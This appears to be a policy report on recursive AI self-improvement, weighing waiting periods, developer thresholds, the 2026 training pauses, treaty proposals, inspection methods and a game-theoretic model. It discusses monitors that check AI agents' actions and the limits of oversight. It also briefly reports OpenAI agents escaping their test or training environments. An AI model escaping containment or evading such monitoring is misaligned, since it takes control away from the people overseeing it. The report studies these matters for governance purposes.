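Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If computing power stays the same, labour has to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If computing power also doubles, labour only has to double, because 2^0.55 (about 1.46) times 2^0.45 (about 1.37) is 2. With fixed computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress only about 13 times.

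This dispute is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. AI help achieves much more when the supply of computers grows with it, which matters to an owner trying to control the loop. The exponents are also estimates. If experiments need labour and computing power in fixed proportion, extra labour alone would soon stop helping.

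Self-improvement may also face more basic limits. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, notes that physics limits how much any computer can calculate, though today's machines are nowhere near those limits. He thinks testing could be a more immediate obstacle, since a system would need to measure intelligence above its own, and nobody knows how to do that. Small errors that are harmless at first could also build up over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.

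He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information, because the hundredth version can be described by giving the first version and the number 100, and even very large numbers take few digits to write. But the proof concerns a program that works in isolation, while an AI company adds new data, experimental results and its employees' ideas in every round. A small amount of information can also allow a large improvement, as when AlphaZero became superhuman at board games from little more than the rules.

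Yampolskiy's attempt to prove that self-improvement is impossible in general is less convincing. He argues that if a program could rewrite itself to solve a harder problem, it must have been able to solve that problem all along. This treats anything the program could do after a rewrite as something it can already do. An owner would still have to deal with the difference between the program before and after the rewrite.

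### Where people can interrupt the loop

An owner could try to stop recursive self-improvement by restricting computing power, large training runs, or the use of new models in research, or by withholding human approval for the steps that need it.

Agents need computers to test ideas and train successors, and a company's managers can decide how many its researchers may use. Tadepalli thinks the evidence favours rules that restrict computing power for research. Such limits weaken as researchers find more efficient methods, because the same chips then produce a better model. Chips can be used either for research or to serve paying customers, and an outsider can't tell which by counting them. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

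A large training run is a natural place to stop because someone has to commit a great deal of equipment to it for weeks, so it would be hard for a company to start one by accident. But a company can improve its AI between large runs by changing the scaffolding, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. A rule that covers only runs above a certain size also gives the company a reason to get more out of smaller ones.

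The company could instead train the new model but keep it out of AI research for a time. The previous model would continue to do that work, so each improvement would no longer speed up the next. Some people propose waiting periods of this kind for AI developers. However, the previous model would still help with research, and it may already be very good. Research is also hard to separate from ordinary programming. An employee might use the new model to repair a data-processing tool for a commercial product, and a colleague might later use the repaired tool to prepare training data. The company would also have to keep its best model from the employees who could benefit most from it.

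People could in principle stop the loop at any step by withholding approval, but they now see very few of the steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reached a person.

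It would make more sense to require human approval only for a few large decisions, such as whether to start a training run or let a new model join the research. Even for these, the company has a commercial reason to make approval quick, since its agents already spend most of their time waiting for people. People may also defer to an AI that argues the process is safe, as Conitzer warned. The person approving a training run at Anthropic today would rely largely on code that Claude wrote, and probably on test results that Claude helped to grade.

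## Waiting periods, thresholds and pauses at the developers

Anthropic plans to keep each new frontier model out of most AI research for its first two weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the trial on 30 November 2026 and asked for a law that would make every leading developer wait much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies have to slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

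### What a waiting period limits

The trial applies to any model that advances the frontier. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company may later lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Lifland (2026) quotes the proposed law in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The law would impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could increase the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the law would apply only to frontier companies and exempt safety work.

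Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention or understanding. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and to give people time to study a model before it helps build another.

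The rule limits how many generations can build on one another in a year. If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help with the next, there can be at most 365 / 14, or about 26, generations. With a 60-day wait the limit is 6, and with a 90-day wait it is 4. These figures assume that training takes no time. In practice it takes weeks or months, so a 14-day wait hardly limits the number of generations at present, though it can still delay each one. The rule also doesn't limit how many models a company can train side by side.

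The delay is usually shorter than the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose research would be *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company then does work that would have taken *w* / *g* days with the new model, so it loses *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Waiting period | Longest chain in a year | Days lost if the new model makes research 10% faster | Days lost if it makes research twice as fast |
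|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 60 days | 6 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 90 days | 4 | 8.2 | 45 |

The rule therefore slows a company only a little while each model is slightly better than the last, and more as the improvements get larger, which is roughly what a control rod should do. But the time lost per generation can never exceed the waiting period, however good the new model is.

Published simulations also show modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar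 work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by two weeks and four weeks respectively.

Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range. His 60-to-90-day case generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

The delays are also short compared with what Amodei hoped for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and Gould and Bostock note that he spoke of buying "an extra year or two". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14 days absurdly inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that the capabilities he worries about will arrive six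 generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

### Where the rule has gaps

Exempt research can make models more capable as well as safer. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The article compares the trial to a written instruction that a coding agent may ignore, unlike a block built into the software, which would stop the agent.

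A law would need more exact terms. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer couldn't later swap in a different model. The developer could then use the version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

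Under this proposal, the wait applies to a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by making many small upgrades. An auditor could release one version early in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and a corrected model could counter it.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that banning this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let improved methods pile up for later use. The drawback of allowing it is that people might spend the wait testing a version the company has already improved on.

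The AI Futures Project has briefly discussed a much stricter rule, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. A chain of AIs building their successors could then grow by little more than one generation a year. But even this rule would let the older models continue doing AI research.

### Incumbents and the regulator

Freedom Bunker reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. Le Pogam also objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off.

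The first objection applies better to the rest of the proposed law than to the waiting period. Smaller companies would be exempt from the wait, so it would at first slow the leaders and help others catch up. Under the rest of the law, though, a small company approaching the frontier would suddenly need risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators, all of which the incumbents would already have.

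Dependence on the regulator is a more serious problem. An agency that could lengthen the wait and block training might favour one company over another, or judge badly. In June, Amodei asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and in his November essay he asked for a well-defined administrative process. Such procedures would make abuse harder, but they wouldn't give an agency the knowledge to judge a model that experts disagree about.

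Lifland agrees that contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He also says that evaluators placed inside the companies haven't had the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

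### Thresholds for automated research

A waiting period applies to every new model that is sufficiently better than the last. The companies' own safety frameworks instead set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must act. Each of the three leading US developers has set thresholds for the ability to automate AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model more strongly against theft. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI is then supposed to halt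 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches one threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches another when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At either threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and a safety review before the model is released or used internally on a large scale. Google's own governance bodies decide whether to allow that release or use.

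In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for a model that could do everything an entry-level remote researcher at the company does, and a higher one for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Once a model reached the lower threshold, the company needed better security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met these requirements.

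The same company could cross one developer's threshold but not another's. METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's pace arguably meets DeepMind's test of substantially faster progress, but it is far from the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's. A threshold based on speed can also be crossed only after the loop has accelerated. In all three frameworks, the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

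The companies can also rewrite the consequences. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy leaves out close races, where the old pledge would have mattered most. Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules.

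### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Preparing one before training could stop a dangerous model from being created. But the developer has to rely on evidence from smaller or older models, because it can't yet test the new one. The argument could also fail in the way Bowkis and colleagues described, where many reassuring results depend on one mistaken theory.

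Amodei makes a similar proposal in his essay. A government agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he doesn't propose specific values for the thresholds. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge how safe a model is.

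OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, because they think even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if people couldn't understand it. Society could relax the limits as safety methods improve, and they want proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they say they would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future.

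Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. They call perplexity the closest thing to an IQ for models. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

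OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness when measuring self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, made large gains with a frozen model, whose perplexity would not have changed. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

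The essay also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei, by contrast, argues against relying on self-regulation alone, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after its agents got out of their test or training environments. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reporting by Axios, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for solving tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

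Anthropic took narrower measures in the same period and did not stop training altogether. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, went further. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. If OpenAI applied this literally, it also stopped using those models for AI research, because a research agent needs tools to write code and run experiments. No other pause of 2026 appears to have interrupted so much of the self-improvement loop. OpenAI could presumably still use its less capable models.

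How this pause ended is much less clear. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. In early December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* still left it unclear whether the pause was in force. But by then, in *AI #197*, thezvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. OpenAI had probably resumed at least some of the suspended work, since it is unlikely to have released such a model without testing it with tools.

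In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks later. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. In recent months the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

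Research continues during the delay. Smaller-scale work will make up part of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to a note to Amodei's essay reported in Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Both claims can be true because a model can arrive weeks late while the research that leads to more dangerous models hardly slows down.

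Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. This affects customers more than the self-improvement loop, because employees can still use the models in their research, as they did while the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Anthropic has separately postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is more likely to slow research.

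Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic had already told investors in a prospectus on 26 October that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month. The article takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators from METR, who began working with the company in October, might be able to confirm it.

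### The pressure to restart

These episodes show that a developer can interrupt its own loop for weeks, even in a close race. They are weaker evidence that it could do so for a year, or that it would stop before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay is the main example of a pause that wasn't prompted by an incident, and Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

The longer a company waits, the more it risks falling behind. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company paused without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that month, though agreement looked difficult. Google didn't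 stop, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Investors have been surprisingly tolerant of the delay. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, but its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. The delay also cost Anthropic little immediate revenue because its existing products remained on sale. A pause that stopped the company from selling its best models would test investors' tolerance more.

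A shortage of computing power may make a short pause easier, because chips that a company isn't using for training can often serve paying customers instead. In September, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The freed chips help for a few weeks, but customers may leave if a competitor then releases a better model.

Companies and politicians most often cite competition with China as their reason for not stopping. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead if China doesn't slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow down somewhat, because its developers learn from American models and methods. It estimates that they are six or seven months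 behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, US developers have more time to pause than they usually claim, though not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small.

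## Bans across companies and countries

If only one company pauses, its competitors can carry on. Stopping recursive self-improvement for long would require rules that cover every company capable of it, in every country with enough AI chips. Several groups have proposed such rules, but no country appears to have adopted them.

### What a ban would have to define, detect and punish

A ban could forbid a result, such as superintelligence, or something needed to reach it, such as very large training runs. It could also forbid research that makes AI more capable, or only the use of AI in that research.

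A ban on AI-assisted research would target self-improvement most directly, but such research is hard to separate from ordinary programming. A ban on superintelligence avoids that problem, but a company could run its improvement loop at full speed without breaking the rule until it succeeded. A limit on training runs is easy to state but doesn't cover improvements to scaffolding.

Conitzer notes that a company may never face a clear decision to begin recursive self-improvement, but that people could create that decision by drawing a red line, though they haven't agreed where to draw it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

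The less likely inspectors are to catch a violation of a ban, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. A company that expects to gain 100 by cheating would have to face a penalty above 200 if inspectors would catch it half the time, and above 1,000 if they would catch it one time in ten. A company that expects to dominate the world economy may not be deterred by any fine it could pay, so the stricter proposals rely more on chip controls, criminal law and pressure between states.

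### What the proposals would forbid

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by July 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early supporters.

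Scientists may find it hard to agree on what would make recursive self-improvement safe. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for starting it. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others listed many conditions, from reducing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because the members were imagining different results. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, while others expected one that runs its own factories, or one whose reasoning people can't follow at all.

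Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed ban, as a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

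The treaty also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the treaty. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the offending project themselves. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades.

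Their treaty restricts research as well as training. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares also want research restricted. One paper in 2017 introduced the algorithm behind today's language models. If another breakthrough let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments would need much more intrusive measures, which would also fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they guess that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations.

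In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) instead proposes limiting the computing power used to train and run AI. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would agree on the limits with governments and could lower them as algorithms improved.

Political leaders have asked for much less. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The call doesn't mention self-improvement, and its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν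 διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The call isn't binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign.

A week later, Brakel replied for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that this was a good first step but not enough. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who had called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). Brakel doesn't explain how a company would know that it had stayed within the limit.

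The Institute for Security and Technology's initiative might help with that. It plans to identify risk thresholds, design ways to monitor self-modifying systems, and write guidance with developers, but it doesn't propose a ban. Developers know best which measurements would be informative, but they benefit from high thresholds.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Could AI still do AI research? |
|---|---|---|
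| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Yes, short of that goal |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Not to make general-purpose AI more capable |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Research on more powerful or efficient algorithms | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Using more computing power than the agreed limit | Yes, within the limit |
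| Leaders' call of September 2026 | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Brakel | Self-improvement beyond an unstated limit | Within the limit |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Nothing so far | Yes, with monitoring |

### What the law requires now

No law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to forbid a company from using its own models to build better ones. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the practice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

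The Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, list models "training other models" among the risks to consider. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the EU market, and the recitals also suggest that a model used only for internal processes may fall outside them. AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so the Act may apply only after a model has helped to build its successor.

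The United States has no federal law of this kind. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. This gives officials some information about the improvement loop but no power to stop it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

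In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lead sponsors of three state laws called that summer's incidents a warning shot. But President Trump vowed that month not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

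The UK has no law specifically for frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion, but they exempt companies that develop and use the technology without offering it to the public. An AI company's internal research would be exempt.

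US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns before a summit in September 2026, and Axios reported afterwards that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A channel or a dialogue doesn't restrict anyone, but negotiators would need something similar before they could discuss a treaty.

### What inspectors could find

Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they take thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, power consumption, inspections and intelligence to locate existing chips, and tracking new ones from the factory. They think tracking only new chips would be too risky, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

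Research on algorithms is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations. At a realistic speed, eight H100s perform that many operations in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

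However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret laboratory might have many promising algorithms but no way to find out which ones work at scale. If it tried to run the larger tests in a monitored data centre, inspectors who reviewed the training code could notice an unfamiliar method. This check wouldn't work if the laboratory had its own large, secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

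Scher lists 28 measures that could help and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective against secret projects. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated review of code, with people looking only at suspicious cases. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

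Some precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the other state can't refuse. No member has ever used this right.

Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative. The reduction is also less reassuring than it seems, because those who continued might be the most determined and best funded.

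Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts. Governments can monitor an AI's work more closely than a person's without raising the same objections, but only on chips they know about. Inspectors could scan what people ask models to do, though users might disguise forbidden research as ordinary programming. Inspectors could also restrict chips to running approved models. Scher compares this to the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

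Another measure would ban training models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5 percent of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Such a rule would presumably exclude most future coding assistants. Scher and colleagues wanted an agreement before AI could do much of the research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, so an agreement signed now would probably have to cover both.

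### Why limits on computing power wear out

A limit on training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a group of 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under their treaty. It assumes each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

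| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed for what first took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

In the fifth year, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as those the treaty originally prohibited drops below 10²², the treaty's threshold for requiring approval. Anyone could then legally train such a model.

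An agency could keep lowering the limits, as Aguirre suggests, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were possible, which is their main reason for wanting to restrict research. If a research ban slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual speed, the hundredfold drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about 42 years instead of about four.

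Progress isn't that regular, though. The algorithm introduced in 2017 reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. If a secret laboratory made a similar discovery, inspectors might have little warning. On the other hand, Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. If they help less in small training runs, anyone using 16 chips would take longer to catch up than the table suggests.

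### A game between two rivals

Even with good inspections, a government will keep to a ban only if it expects to do better by complying. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either starts recursive self-improvement or refrains. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1 and causes both players an expected harm of *r*.

Suppose first that harms add up, so two processes do twice as much damage as one. If neither player starts, both get 0. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. At *r* = 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

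| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A refrains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1/4 by starting. The same is true for B, so both start and each ends up with −1/2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither started. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, so it is the better choice whenever *r* is below 1. Both players lose by starting together only if 1 − 2*r* is negative, which requires *r* to be above 1/2. The dilemma therefore exists only for *r* between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 1/4, for example, each player gets 1/2 when both start, and neither has a reason to want a ban.

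At *r* = 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does.

| Harms add up | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

In this case, a government that understood the risk would refrain even without a treaty. Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that a second process adds no harm. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ended humanity or never did, and nobody knew which.

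| Second start adds no harm | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

A now does best to copy B. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −1/2 by starting. If B starts, A will suffer the harm either way, so it does better to start too and collect the benefit. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both start or that both refrain, and both players prefer that both refrain.

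Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and either neighbour lights candles, it will burn down whatever the other does. He thinks they could get into this situation out of habit, if both had always lit tiny candles safely and then shops sold only large ones. AI developers may likewise be continuing a race that began when the risks were smaller.

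In this situation, each player should refrain if it is sure enough that the other will. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B refrains. A gets 1 − *r* if it starts and expects −*r* × (1 − *q*) if it refrains, so it should refrain if *q* is above 1/*r*. That threshold is two thirds at *r* = 3/2 and 10 percent at *r* = 10, so fairly weak inspections could be enough for governments that think the danger is very large.

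Assurance doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will refrain still gains by starting. At *r* = 3/4, the expected penalty for starting has to be more than 1/4 of the benefit. If inspectors would catch a violation half the time, the penalty itself has to be more than half of the benefit.

A government's view of the danger therefore determines what kind of agreement would work. A government that mainly expects separate accidents and cyberattacks, with damage somewhat smaller than its own gains, has a reason to sign a ban and then break it. One that fears extinction more than it values winning mostly needs to know what its rival is doing. One that expects only small harms will see any ban as a loss.

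Whether harms add up also matters when *r* is below 1. If a second start adds no harm and *r* is 3/4, each player gets 1/4 when both start, so the dilemma disappears. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two assumptions. If a second start adds half as much harm as the first, the players face the dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and the game has two stable outcomes when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, each player does better to refrain whatever the other does.

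The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A thinks *r* is 1/4 and starts, while B thinks it is 3/2. If a second start adds no harm, B starts too, even though it expects a disaster. Persuading A that the danger is real may then achieve more than improving inspections. But Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to call it safe, so governments would be choosing without a reliable value for *r*.

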